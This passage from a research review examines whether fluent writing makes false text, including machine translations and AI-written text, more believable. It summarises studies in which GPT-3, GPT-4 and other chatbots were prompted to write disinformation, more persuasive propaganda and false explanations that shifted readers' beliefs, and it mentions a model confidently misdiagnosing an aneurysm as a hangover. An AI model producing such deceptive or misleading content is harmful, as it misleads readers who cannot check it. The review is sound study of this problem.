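- **Readers may have had nothing to compare the text with.** The British participants read clean and faulty texts in one sitting, which should make differences stand out, as they do in experiments on ease of reading. Each Brazilian participant saw only one text. This can't explain the Slovak result, since those students read clean and faulty messages together.

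Both experiments with null results also used true messages. Readers might pay more attention to mistakes when a claim already seems odd, so neither experiment rules out an effect on false messages.

Experiments with news articles fall somewhere in between. Gramacho and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Appelman and Bolls in which people read an article faster, remembered more of it and found it more credible when it had no grammar mistakes than when it had ten. Appelman and Schmierbach later repeated the experiment with a larger sample and up to 30 mistakes. According to NewsLab's *How grammatical errors affect perceptions of news articles*, mistakes can lower an article's perceived quality and credibility, depending on how many there are and how much readers know and care about grammar. Thirty mistakes is far more than a reader would expect from a newspaper or a modern chatbot.

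There is very little evidence from outside the laboratory. *Grammar, spelling error rates persist in digital news* (Beede and Mulnix, 2017) compared error rates at seven American news outlets with survey respondents' reported trust in each one. NewsLab reports a moderate association overall. But seven outlets is a very small sample, and Americans trust or distrust them for political reasons. Fox News had the lowest error rate of the seven. Beede and Mulnix call the influence of errors on credibility "not so straightforward".

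### Whether readers act differently

Of these studies, only the Brazilian experiment measured intentions separately from belief. Participants said how likely they were to advise friends and family about the vaccine, and the 688 who had not been vaccinated said how likely they were to get it. Mistakes made no reliable difference to any of these answers. This is to be expected if mistakes hardly changed belief, so the result doesn't show whether a real drop in belief would have changed what people did.

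Other evidence about behaviour is less relevant than it looks. Fred Vultee of Wayne State University used eight real articles that were poorly edited, and careful editing affected readers' willingness to pay for news, according to the American Press Institute's *The value of copy editing*. But editors fix more than spelling, and someone can refuse to pay for an article and still believe it. Witchel and colleagues also cite a 2017 study in which recruiters rated job applications. Five spelling errors hurt an application about as much as having much less relevant experience, and ten hurt it no more than five. But a recruiter is judging the writer, and spelling is direct evidence of how well an applicant writes.

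The table shows what each experiment with planted mistakes measured.

| Experiment | Opinion of the writer | Belief in the claim | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boland and Queen | Lower | No measure | No measure |
| Cox and colleagues | Less expert; no overall change in trustworthiness | No measure | No measure |
| *The Effect of Types of Language Mistakes* | Lower | Lower, indirectly | No measure |
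| Witchel and colleagues (2020 and 2022) | No measure | Lower, on a scale that includes intention | Part of the same scale |
| Greškovičová and colleagues | No measure | No reliable change | No measure |
| Gramacho and colleagues | No measure | No reliable change overall | No reliable change |

Spelling and grammar mistakes most clearly affect what readers think of the writer. The evidence for other effects gets weaker the closer they are to the outcomes that cause harm. This may be partly due to which mistakes and topics each team happened to choose. Still, a developer who read only the studies of emails and reviews would probably overestimate how much clumsy writing protects readers.

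### Varying truth and mistakes together

None of these experiments gave readers both true and false claims, each with and without mistakes, and apparently no other published experiment has. Without one, we can't tell whether mistakes reduce belief more in false claims or in true ones.

Research on essay grading comes fairly close to testing this. Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, had more than 300 college students each mark one of two essays on globalisation out of 100. One was well written but didn't properly answer the question. The other answered it fully but contained 20 planted language errors. Education students gave the well-written essay an average of 79.6 and the one with errors 72.8, while business students gave them 67.8 and 73.1. Rezaei and Lovorn had expected the reverse, since the education students had training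 in assessment.

They then had the students mark the essays again with a scoring guide that gave only 10 of the 100 points to spelling, grammar and similar matters. Education students still scored the polished essay higher, 68.0 to 58.5, and business students rated the two almost equally. Rezaei and Lovorn conclude that the quality of the writing influenced markers more than the content did. But nobody marked a version of the correct essay without the errors, so we can't tell how many points it lost because of them. The polished essay was also incomplete rather than false, and a teacher can give an essay a high mark without believing it.

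In the 2020 multiple sclerosis experiment, misspellings lowered the ratings of all nine texts, from the least trusted, which averaged 33 without misspellings, to the most trusted, which averaged 62. If the same is true of both true and false advice, clumsy writing makes readers more suspicious without helping them tell which advice is false. Witchel and colleagues did not sort their texts into true and false, but a neurologist could do so quickly, and they could then compare how much five misspellings lowered the ratings of each kind.

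## What translation shows about errors readers cannot see

Someone who reads an English translation of a Korean speech and knows no Korean can tell whether the English is good, but not whether it matches what the speaker said. Machine translation is therefore an unusually good test of van Deemter's premise, because its readers often have little except the writing to judge by. Readers of health advice or trivia may know something about the subject, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of good or bad writing.

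Translation researchers score fluency separately from *adequacy*, which is how fully a translation keeps the meaning of the source. Adequacy isn't quite the same as truth, because an adequate translation of a false statement is also false. But an inadequate translation misinforms readers about what the original says.

### How wrong translations became fluent

Until the mid-2010s, the leading translation programs were statistical. They assembled sentences from short phrases matched across the two languages, and readers could usually tell when they failed. The neural systems that replaced them choose each word using both the source and the words they have already written. If the source is unlike anything in their training data, they can in effect ignore it and still produce good English.

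*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared neural and statistical systems on kinds of text they had not been trained on. One test sentence was a German film subtitle meaning "Look around you". A neural system trained only on translations of the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls." A statistical system trained only on medical documents produced "Schaue by dich around." Both translations are useless, but only the second looks wrong. In another example, the police "closed in on" a man. The neural system's translation was that they "stabbed him", while the statistical system had no translation for the verb and left it in German: "police einkesselte him".

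The contrast had exceptions. One neural system turned the subtitle into "Sughum gravecorn", and one statistical system turned it into "And you see." To measure the contrast, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained one system of each kind on medical text and tested both on software text, law, subtitles and the Koran. One of the three researchers rated 100 translations from each subject without knowing which system had produced them. On the unfamiliar subjects, 35 percent of the neural translations were inadequate but at least partly fluent, compared with 4 percent of the statistical ones.

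The two systems scored 11.7 and 11.8 out of 100 on these subjects, on a standard automatic measure of overlap with a human translation. By that measure, the neural system translated unfamiliar text no worse than the other, but its failures were much harder to see. The 35 percent figure comes from an old system under deliberately hard conditions, so it doesn't show how often current systems fail this way.

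### Which errors cost a system trust

In a pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) tested how disfluent and misleading machine translations affect readers' trust. They showed 89 people in the United States five translated news passages. The first three translations were good and the same for everyone. For the fourth passage, 29 people saw a good translation, 32 saw a disfluent one and 28 saw a misleading one, which was fluent but had the wrong meaning. The fifth translation was good for everyone. Participants rated their trust in the system after reading each translation, and again after seeing a human translation of the same passage.

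Martindale and Carpuat expected the misleading translation to damage trust the most. In an earlier experiment on recognising faces, people lost more trust in an automated adviser when they had accepted its wrong answer than when they had rejected it. In the translation study, however, the disfluent translation damaged trust more. Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after people saw it, or nearly 0.9 standard deviations, though it recovered as soon as they saw another good translation. After the misleading translation, trust in the system fell by 0.21, which was not reliably different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Seeing the human version didn't lower people's trust in the misleading translation itself either, with the average going from 3.00 to 3.11.

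That penalty is larger than the one from five misspellings in the multiple sclerosis experiments, but the disfluent passage had worse problems than spelling. Half of the people who had understood all the other translations failed a simple comprehension question about it. Readers may have been reacting to a text they couldn't follow, so the penalty may reflect poor clarity as much as poor fluency.

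The study also used only one passage for each kind of error, and it did not check whether people understood the human translation. Some who saw the misleading version may never have realised that it had misled them. The change it found was in people's trust in the program, not in their belief in what a passage says.

Still, the comparison is closer than it first appears to the one van Deemter's premise depends on. The disfluent translation was also fairly inadequate, so readers saw two faulty versions of the same passage, one fluent and one garbled, and the garbled one reduced their trust in the system far more.

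A larger study measured belief more directly. Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021), in *Machine Translation Believability*, had 63 professional translators rate machine translations of 1,976 short segments from TED talks. The translators first saw only the English and rated its fluency and its *believability*, meaning how likely it seemed to match the meaning of the original. Then they saw the Arabic, Farsi or Korean source and rated adequacy.

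Believability correlated more strongly with fluency (0.94) than with adequacy (0.73). About 93 percent of the fluent segments were believable, compared with 10 percent of the disfluent ones. Depending on the language, 19 to 25 percent of the inadequate translations were believable, and these are the ones that could mislead a reader.

The 0.94 probably overstates how much fluency matters. The same people rated fluency and believability before seeing the source, so a good or bad overall impression could have pushed both scores in the same direction. "Fluent" and "believable" mean only that a segment scored above the raters' own averages. Nobody edited the segments to make them more or less fluent, and a passage that is hard to translate may come out both ungrammatical and odd.

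The exceptions show that readers also consider whether the content makes sense. "We need a human body. we should eat it" was fluent but not believable, and it was a mistranslation. "There was a fire on 9 days ago" has a grammar mistake, but the raters believed it, and it was adequate. Common sense can also mislead, since the raters didn't believe "I am the emperor of orange", which was adequate. A reader who can't see the source can still check whether the content is plausible, but this check catches absurd mistranslations and misses reasonable-sounding ones.

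### When readers miss even the visible errors

The most informative experiment took place at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, asked visitors to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum and find something she had lost. They excluded incomplete responses and those from people who took part with a companion, which left 452 participants.

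Each participant read four messages in Spanish, each with an English translation. For each one they rated whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic. They then chose which of two pictures matched the Spanish message and rated their confidence, and the program told them whether they had chosen correctly. The first and last translations were correct. The second and third contained errors, and the type of error depended on the group:

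- **Fluency errors** made the English odd but still pointed to the right picture, as in "I looked at the children's bros in the library room", where "bros" should have been "books".
- **Harmless adequacy errors** changed the meaning but also still pointed to the right picture.
- **Harmful adequacy errors** changed the meaning and pointed to the wrong picture.

Some mistranslations appeared as both harmless and harmful errors, depending on the pictures shown with them. One Spanish message meant there were several small screens, but the English version was "There were several girls in glasses." In the harmless condition, the right picture showed a globe with screens featuring women in glasses, which fit either meaning. In the harmful condition, the right picture showed framed screens on a wall, and the wrong one showed an audience watching a picture of a girl in glasses.

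The results depended on how much Spanish people knew:

| Knowledge of Spanish | People | Noticed fluency errors | Noticed adequacy errors | Harmful errors led to more wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

"Noticed" here means that people rated the faulty translations reliably lower than the correct ones. The type of error did not reliably affect how confident people were in their choice of picture, so people misled by a translation were apparently about as confident as everyone else.

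People who knew some Spanish, who made up most of the sample, responded as van Deemter would expect. They marked down the clumsy translations, which were harmless, but despite their Spanish they accepted the fluent mistranslations, some of which led them to choose the wrong picture.

Participants also rated how willing they would be to use the translator again, on a five-point scale. The average was 2.81 after fluency errors, 2.90 after harmful adequacy errors and 3.00 after harmless adequacy errors. The two lower scores differed reliably from 3.00 but not from each other. The differences were small, but odd wording that misled nobody reduced people's willingness to use the translator again about as much as errors that had just made them choose wrongly.

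The people who knew no Spanish complicate the argument, because they did not mark down even the fluency errors. English speakers who couldn't see the Spanish had spotted these errors when Xiao and colleagues tested the materials. If people who depend entirely on a translation accept "the children's bros" as readily as correct English, clumsy wording isn't making them suspicious, so fluency can't make them much more trusting.

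Xiao and colleagues think these people relied on the translations because they had no strategy for assessing them, not because they were sure the translations were right. They may also have assumed that the English was strange because the Spanish was. Clumsy writing protects readers only if they notice that a sentence is odd and also conclude that its content is unreliable.

This result is fairly weak evidence, however. If the 63 people who knew no Spanish were divided evenly, only about 21 saw each type of error, and each person saw just two faulty translations. With so few people, a moderate drop in the ratings could easily go undetected. The fluency errors also varied in kind. For example, "I wrote my thoughts on the sticky book" is grammatical, and the error is mostly in its meaning.

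The museum experiment also had no clumsy translation that pointed to the wrong picture, because every fluency error was harmless by design. So it can't show whether visible mistakes would have kept anyone from choosing the wrong picture. Participants had to pick one and couldn't ask a Spanish speaker, as a suspicious reader outside a museum might.

### Giving readers something to check against

If the problem is that readers can't judge adequacy, showing them the source in a language they know should help. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* with 306 people, nearly all native English speakers. They told participants that a program was translating English texts into Chinese and back, and showed them the original and final English together, so participants could compare the two line by line.

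In reality the researchers had prepared both versions in advance. ChatGPT paraphrased each text to make it easy to read, and a researcher then restored content the paraphrase had lost to make the more faithful version. Some participants read simple stories that ChatGPT wrote for primary-school pupils. Others read passages, with sentences averaging 72 words, from a nineteenth-century translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*.

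For the simple stories, people rated the faithful version higher, at 5.85 against 5.27 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.57 standard deviations. For Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, they rated the two versions almost the same, at 5.23 and 5.21, even though the faithful version kept much more of the original. It scored 0.45 for content-word overlap with the source, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.14 for the easier version. Mao and colleagues call this an "evaluability gap", meaning that readers could see the source but their ratings did not reflect how much of it had survived.

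One possible reason is that comparing two difficult texts is hard. Another is that people noticed the missing content but didn't mind, because they were glad to have a readable version of Marcus Aurelius. A single rating of overall quality can't distinguish between these explanations. There were also only two texts at each level, and they differed in genre and age as well as difficulty. The researchers collected ratings of the easier versions and the more faithful versions in separate periods, so they didn't randomly assign people to one or the other.

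When readers in the study could tell which version was more accurate, they favoured it. They didn't prefer the easier version in either case, so the study doesn't show that readers value ease over accuracy. Reiter (2018), in *Does Deep Learning Prefer Readability over Accuracy?*, recalls a similar result from an evaluation of weather forecasts. When evaluators thought that one forecast was more accurate and another more readable, they judged the accurate one more appropriate in 55 percent of cases and the readable one in 18 percent. So readers probably accept fluent mistranslations mainly because they can't see the errors, not because they care more about style.

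Readers who don't know the source language need another way to check a translation. Martindale and Carpuat (2025), in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, tried giving them a second translation. Twenty-six American intelligence analysts who knew little or no Persian read machine-translated comments from Iranian news sites and decided which were relevant to questions about the war in Ukraine or about Hezbollah and ISIS.

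Adding a second neural translation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.26, which would raise an analyst's accuracy from 75 percent to about 87 percent. Adding output from an old rule-based system instead multiplied the odds by 1.52, which would raise it from 75 percent to about 82 percent. The rule-based output was very clumsy, with alternatives such as "who/when" where a word was ambiguous and phrases run together, as in "long live+Hizbollah". But every word in it corresponded to something in the Persian. One analyst said they looked up a single word in the literal version and then "plugged [it] into the right spot" in the fluent one.

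The size of the benefit depends on the materials. The researchers deliberately included comments that the first system had translated badly and one of the others had translated adequately, so a second translation had more chance to help than it would in ordinary use. The second translation also made no reliable difference when analysts had to say whether a comment was for or against its subject. Still, the experiment shows that a clumsy translation that stays close to the source can help readers catch a fluent error.

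### An arrest over "good morning"

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo of himself on Facebook, leaning against a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement in the West Bank where he worked. The Arabic caption meant "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested him, according to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017). *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) reports that a police spokeswoman confirmed the arrest was "on suspicion of incitement". The police released him after a few hours, once questioning revealed the mistake. Facebook apologised to him and his family in a statement to Gizmodo (*Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning'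 as 'Attack Them'*).

This looks like a textbook case of van Deemter's worry, provided the translation was fluent. "Hurt them" is correct English. The officers probably relied on the Hebrew, and a reader who commented on the linguistics blog post *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (Language Log, 2017) identified the verb in the screenshot as one meaning to strike or harm. None of these accounts mentions a language mistake in the Hebrew, and Martindale and colleagues cite the case as an example of a "believable mistranslation". So the translation was fluent, but almost any translation would have been, because a caption of a word or two leaves hardly any room for bad grammar.

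Much of the caption's credibility came from the photo of a bulldozer that the officers read it with, because attackers had used bulldozers as weapons before. The same words under a harmless photo would have worried the officers much less.

Ordinary clumsiness probably wouldn't have prevented the arrest either. "Hurt thme" still reads as a threat, and a typo would hardly reassure an officer looking for threats. A different flaw might have helped: older statistical systems left words outside their vocabulary untranslated. Commenters on Language Log suggested that Facebook's system had matched the caption, a colloquial greeting, to a similar-looking word or picked an obscure dictionary meaning. If it had left the greeting in Arabic, the officers would have had no threat to act on and an obvious reason to ask someone who could read it.

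Readers can infer from a misspelling that the writing is careless, but not which part of the meaning is wrong. An untranslated word protects them much better because the visible flaw and the error have the same cause, so the word marks exactly where the translation failed. The officers had no such warning, but they could have checked the translation anyway. According to Haaretz, no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest.

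## Whether readers believe false text written by language models

A chatbot's answer is nearly always well written, whether right or wrong. If van Deemter's premise is correct, readers should believe the wrong answers more than they would believe clumsier versions of them. Researchers have tested many times since 2019 whether readers believe false AI-written text, but they have almost always compared it with false text written by people. That comparison makes sense for anyone worried about propaganda, but it is less useful here because people often write well too, and a model that writes its own version of a claim changes far more than the grammar.

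### News stories and tweets from early models

*All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), one of the first such studies, compared a human-written news story with stories by GPT-2, the OpenAI model that came before GPT-3. Readers mostly couldn't tell them apart, and reading the stories did little to change their views on foreign policy. According to Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, readers could spot grammatical or factual errors in a GPT-2 story and still find the story believable.

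Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, collected true and false tweets by real users and had GPT-3 write more of both, for a total of 220, 55 of each kind. The tweets covered 11 subjects that attract misinformation, including vaccines and autism, the flat Earth, and whether antibiotics work on viruses. In an online quiz, 697 people judged whether a selection of the tweets were true.

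| | Written by Twitter users | Written by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| False tweets that people took to be true | 8% | 11% |
| True tweets that people took to be true | 72% | 84% |

Readers were better at telling true tweets from false ones when GPT-3 had written both. Discernment was 73 points for GPT-3's tweets and 64 for the human tweets. People believed GPT-3's false tweets more often than false tweets written by humans, and news coverage of AI and disinformation tends to stress results like this, but the gain for true tweets was four times as large.

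This could be partly because few participants were likely to believe any false tweet. Most people know that the Earth is round, many of the participants had degrees, and the quiz told them to look for falsehoods. But the pattern is the same when belief is measured in odds, which allow for the low starting point. The odds of belief were about 1.4 times higher for GPT-3's false tweets and about 2 times higher for its true ones.

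The tweets were similar in length, so length doesn't explain the difference, but ease of reading might. People spent 21 seconds on a true tweet by GPT-3 and 29 on a true tweet by a person. For false tweets, the times were 20 and 23 seconds. GPT-3's advantage in both reading speed and belief was therefore larger for true tweets. However, the two sets of tweets made different claims. A real user's tweet may be a reply or a joke that makes little sense alone, whereas GPT-3 wrote each of its tweets to be accurate or inaccurate on request. A plainly stated claim is easier to judge than an obscure one, even if both have perfect grammar. Spitale and colleagues also dropped the tweets in which GPT-3 hadn't done as asked, which happened in 22 of 102 requests for disinformation.

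### An experiment that found the opposite

Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, found that people believed AI-written falsehoods less than human-written ones. They showed 20 false statements about COVID-19 to 988 Americans, who didn't know that all 20 were false. Ten were human-written statements from fact-checking websites and an earlier study, and GPT-4 wrote the other ten. Participants rated the human-written statements as accurate 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 36.3 percent for the GPT-4 statements.

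Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that grammar explains the difference from the Twitter study. Tweets by ordinary users may contain mistakes that reveal a falsehood, whereas news rarely contains mistakes, whoever writes it. They are using van Deemter's premise to explain someone else's data. The explanation could be right, but it would account only for GPT-4's lack of advantage, not for why people believed its statements less.

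The more likely reason is that the claims were different. The prompt for GPT-4 was "Write an incorrect statement about COVID-19 and put it in quotation marks." One of its statements was that the virus spreads only in cold weather or dry places. The human statements included "Federal Emergency Management Agency proposes martial law to contain virus." Fact-checkers usually check a false claim only after it has spread, so the claims on their lists tend to be ones that people find believable or at least interesting. GPT-4's claims had not been selected this way. The experiment therefore compares the appeal of two sets of ideas, and the quality of the writing may not have affected the result.

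Despite the difference in belief, participants were about equally willing to share the human-written statements (11.6 percent) and the AI-written ones (11.9 percent). The correlation between believing a statement and being willing to share it was only 0.16. If sharing is the main way a falsehood does harm, a change in belief of this size may matter less than it seems.

### The same story in two versions

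The largest experiment compared human and AI versions of the same stories. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, surveyed 27,227 people in 27 European countries about news of the war in Ukraine. They took real and fake items from human sources, gave each headline to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and asked for a similar headline, some text with more detail, and a picture. Each participant rated eight items on a four-point scale. Four were human versions and four were AI versions, with two real and two fake items in each group. No participant saw both versions of a story.

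The human-written fake items averaged 2.12 for believability and the AI versions about 2.18, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations. AI versions of real items were also rated more believable, by 0.08 standard deviations. Both differences are roughly a fifth of the effect of repeating a statement, and readers' ability to tell real items from fake ones did not change. Willingness to share barely changed either. Whether a person or an AI wrote the text made almost no difference in any group studied, including people who scored well on a test of careful thinking, although they were better at telling real news from fake.

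The experiment had so many participants that the small effect isn't due to chance. But it is weak evidence about fluency, because local experts translated every item from English into the language of each country. Outside the English-speaking countries, people read a translator's prose whether the item was a human original or GPT-4o's version, and translation could have removed any awkward phrasing from the originals. The result is more informative about GPT-4o's other additions, an elaborated story and a custom picture, which hardly made the fake items more believable.

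Smaller studies had mostly similar results. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) covered fake articles on climate change, gender and vaccines. Readers trusted the AI-written and human-written articles equally, except that they trusted the AI-written anti-vaccine articles more.

Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* similarly found that GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as real propaganda on the same six topics.

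PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes a test in which 880 Americans read articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from a real propaganda site, published either before or after the site began using AI. Readers' agreement with the articles and trust in the site did not differ significantly between the two periods. But AI helped the propagandists nearly double the diversity of the site's topics, which fits the emphasis that Crothers and colleagues put on scale.

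### Propaganda rewritten to persuade

A Norwegian project called NxtGenFake reported a clearer advantage for AI in 2026. According to Jære's *Artificial intelligence makes fake news more credible*, Americans rated disinformation without knowing who or what had written it. They found the AI-written texts more credible and more informative than the human ones, and significantly more of them wanted to keep reading the AI ones. The AI texts did not score highly on emotional appeal, which surprised Silje Susanne Alvestad, a linguist on the project.

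Jære gives no sample size or scores, so the advantage could be large or tiny. The article also doesn't identify the texts that people read, but an earlier paper from the project, *Fakespeak in the Age of Large Language Models* (Alvestad, Põldvere and colleagues, 2025), shows how the team produced AI-written propaganda for analysis. They started with 19 human-written articles that were largely true but left out important details or took things out of context. They asked five chatbots for a version of each with the same topic, bias and style but a "more persuasive, compelling and stronger tone".

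If the readers saw texts like these, the comparison was between ordinary propaganda and propaganda rewritten to be more persuasive. The rewriting changed the arguments as well as the prose. All five chatbots' versions used more persuasion techniques on average than the originals, especially emotionally loaded wording, appeals to authority and appeals to fear. They used less name-calling, such as "the snowflakes were thrilled" in one original. Only one researcher had labelled the techniques at that stage, so the counts are provisional.

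Some of these changes could easily make a text more credible, since an article that cites experts and doesn't insult anyone looks more like journalism. Jære reports that the AI's references to authority are often vague, such as "according to researchers", which makes them almost impossible to check. A human propagandist could add that phrase to a badly spelled article and perhaps gain much of the same credibility. Length is a less likely explanation, at least for the texts in the 2025 paper, where the AI versions averaged about 440 words and the originals 465.

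The project is still valuable because it studies text that misleads by omission. Van Deemter's definition of veracity includes telling the whole truth, but most of the other experiments use false claims. A reader can look up whether the Earth is flat, but will find it much harder to notice that an accurate article has left something out.

### False explanations

Chatbots also give reasons for what they assert, and a bad reason might make a falsehood more convincing. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this with 589 Americans in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025). Each person rated 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true") and could revise each rating after getting feedback from an AI system. Another 610 people did the same with trivia.

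One group got only a verdict, such as "This is false". The other got a verdict and an explanation, which GPT-3 had written by completing the phrase "This is false because" or "This is true because". Both groups got correct feedback on some headlines and incorrect feedback on others. The averages below follow from the regression that Danry and colleagues report.

| Feedback from the AI system | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
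|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict only | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Correct verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict only | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

After wrong verdicts with explanations, people believed the false headlines more than the true ones. Most of the increase in belief in false headlines came from the verdict. Replacing a correct verdict with a wrong one raised belief by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation to the wrong verdict raised it by another 0.25. A verdict like "This is true" is grammatical but not especially well written, so people were apparently deferring to a system they took to be checking facts for them.

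For trivia, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false statements by 1.19 points, and adding an explanation raised it by only an estimated 0.01 more. People may have had so little idea of the answers that they accepted whatever the system told them.

Danry and colleagues also found that false explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. For headlines, the average change was 0.68 points after a false explanation and 0.39 after an honest one, going by the labels in their regression table. They suggest this is because false explanations are more novel or emotional, as false news often is. A simpler possibility is that honest explanations had less room to change ratings. Someone who rates a false headline at 1.5 can lower that rating by only half a point but raise it by 3.5.

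The quality of the reasoning also mattered. An explanation counted as logically valid if the verdict had to be true whenever the explanation was true. For the claim that antibiotics work against influenza, "because antibiotics kill all viruses" would be false but valid, since influenza is a virus. "Because doctors prescribe antibiotics every winter" would be true but invalid. Invalid reasoning reduced the effect of false explanations on belief in false headlines by 0.35 points, which left these explanations no more persuasive than a wrong verdict alone. So readers did judge the content to some extent, and fluent writing did little to make a bad argument more persuasive.

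Few personal traits protected people from wrong feedback. Those who scored higher on the test of careful thinking were not reliably better at resisting it. People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by wrong verdicts, but explanations didn't widen that gap. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it when it came with a false explanation. Since they rated their own knowledge, this may reflect overconfidence.

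The experiment tests false reasons about as well as van Deemter could want, but it doesn't test fluency. GPT-3 wrote both the honest and the false explanations, and they did not differ reliably in word count or reading level. The researchers also selected explanations that were relevant and not repetitive. The experiment included no clumsy explanations, so we can't tell how much of the extra 0.25 points would have remained if the grammar had been bad.

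### Wrong answers to ordinary questions

Most people who read false AI-written text are reading a wrong answer to a question they asked, not propaganda. Medicine is the most worrying case, because a reader may act on the answer within minutes. Danry and colleagues mention a model that, given all the symptoms of an aneurysm, produced a confident diagnosis of a hangover. A patient who believed it could miss the emergency treatment an aneurysm needs.

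Shekar, Pataranutaporn and others studied how lay people judge AI-written medical answers, in work published in *NEJM AI*. People trusted the AI answers too much and considered them as valid as doctors' answers, even when the AI answers had low accuracy. This task is closer to everyday use than a quiz about tweets, and the result shows that low accuracy alone doesn't put readers off. But doctors and chatbots differ in what they advise as well as in how they write, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing quality.

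*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) surveyed more than 600 people about passages written by humans and by ChatGPT, presented as plain text or in the style of ChatGPT or Wikipedia. People found ChatGPT's passages clearer and more captivating, but not substantially more competent or trustworthy. If clarity strongly affected credibility, they should have rated ChatGPT's passages higher on those qualities too. However, the study wasn't specifically about false text, and trustworthiness ratings may reflect people's views of the apparent author more than their belief in any particular claim.

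Chatbot users also know that they are reading machine-written text, whereas the experiments on tweets and news concealed this. That knowledge can lower belief. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that an AI label made people doubt headlines more, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. Yet in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, people found text in ChatGPT's own interface about as credible as human writing. Perhaps readers dislike AI-written news but expect AI writing from a chatbot they have chosen to use. Either way, a label's effect on belief is separate from that of good prose.

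### What else changes when a model does the writing

In *Synthetic Lies*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reduced human-written misinformation about COVID-19 to its main elements, such as its story and evidence, and had GPT-3 write new versions from them. Compared with the originals, the new versions tended to add details, acknowledge uncertainty, draw conclusions and imitate a personal tone. They were also more likely to pass the checks that journalists give the public for spotting misinformation, such as whether a text has credible evidence, transparent sources and admitted limitations.

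A reader who follows such a checklist carefully could therefore believe the AI version more because of its content. Extra detail and a personal tone might also raise belief, even if the grammar is no better. When readers believe an AI-written falsehood more than a human-written one, fluency is one of several possible reasons.

The null results for news and propaganda are also hard to interpret. Professional propagandists and fake news sites can usually write grammatical prose, so replacing them with a model may not improve fluency at all. In that case, van Deemter's premise predicts no difference. The null results are evidence against the fear that AI makes falsehoods much more believable, but they don't show that readers would believe a garbled version just as much.

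Tweets offer a better chance of finding an effect, since many people write them carelessly. Spitale and colleagues have 55 false tweets by real users. Someone could correct only the spelling and grammar in those tweets and show each participant either the original or the corrected version. If belief rose from 8 to 11 percent, the corrections alone could account for GPT-3's advantage. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly 1,500 judgments of each version if the judgments were independent, and somewhat more because each participant would judge several tweets. If belief stayed at 8 percent, the advantage would have to come from what GPT-3's tweets said.

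## Length, detail and confidence as rival explanations

A chatbot's answer usually differs from a person's in more than its grammar. It tends to be longer, to contain more facts and figures, and to come without hedges. Any of these could make readers believe a falsehood more, even if the grammar stayed the same. Here is the claim about influenza again, with one thing changed at a time:

| Version | Sentence |
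|---|---|
| Plain | Antibiotics work against influenza. |
| Longer | Antibiotics work against influenza, an illness that many people catch at one time or another during the winter. |
| More claims | Antibiotics work against influenza, shorten the fever by two days and halve the risk of complications. |
| More certain | Antibiotics definitely work against influenza. |
| Less certain | I'm not sure, but I think antibiotics work against influenza. |

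All five sentences are grammatical, so if readers believe some of them more than others, fluency isn't the reason.

### Longer answers

Readers who can't check an answer may take its length as a sign that the writer knows the subject. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 179 people in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Three language models answered exam or trivia questions and explained their answers at three lengths. The long explanations were roughly 65 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones about 25 to 35. The shortest version, about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Participants saw one version for each question and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

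Participants had more confidence in short explanations than in bare answers, and the most confidence in long explanations. But the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Length worked much as repetition does, raising belief in both. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants had more confidence in the right one about 54 percent of the time with long explanations and about 57 percent with bare answers, where guessing would give 50. The models' own internal probabilities favored the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time.

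The long explanations also gave more reasons, however. Nobody padded the short ones with empty words, so the experiment can't separate length from content.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, came closer to separating these explanations. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, had a chatbot argue against it, and measured belief on a 100-point scale before and after. In an experiment with 1,290 people, they changed one feature of the chatbot at a time. Telling it to be brief roughly halved the length of its replies but did not reliably weaken its effect on belief. Only telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoning weakened the effect substantially.

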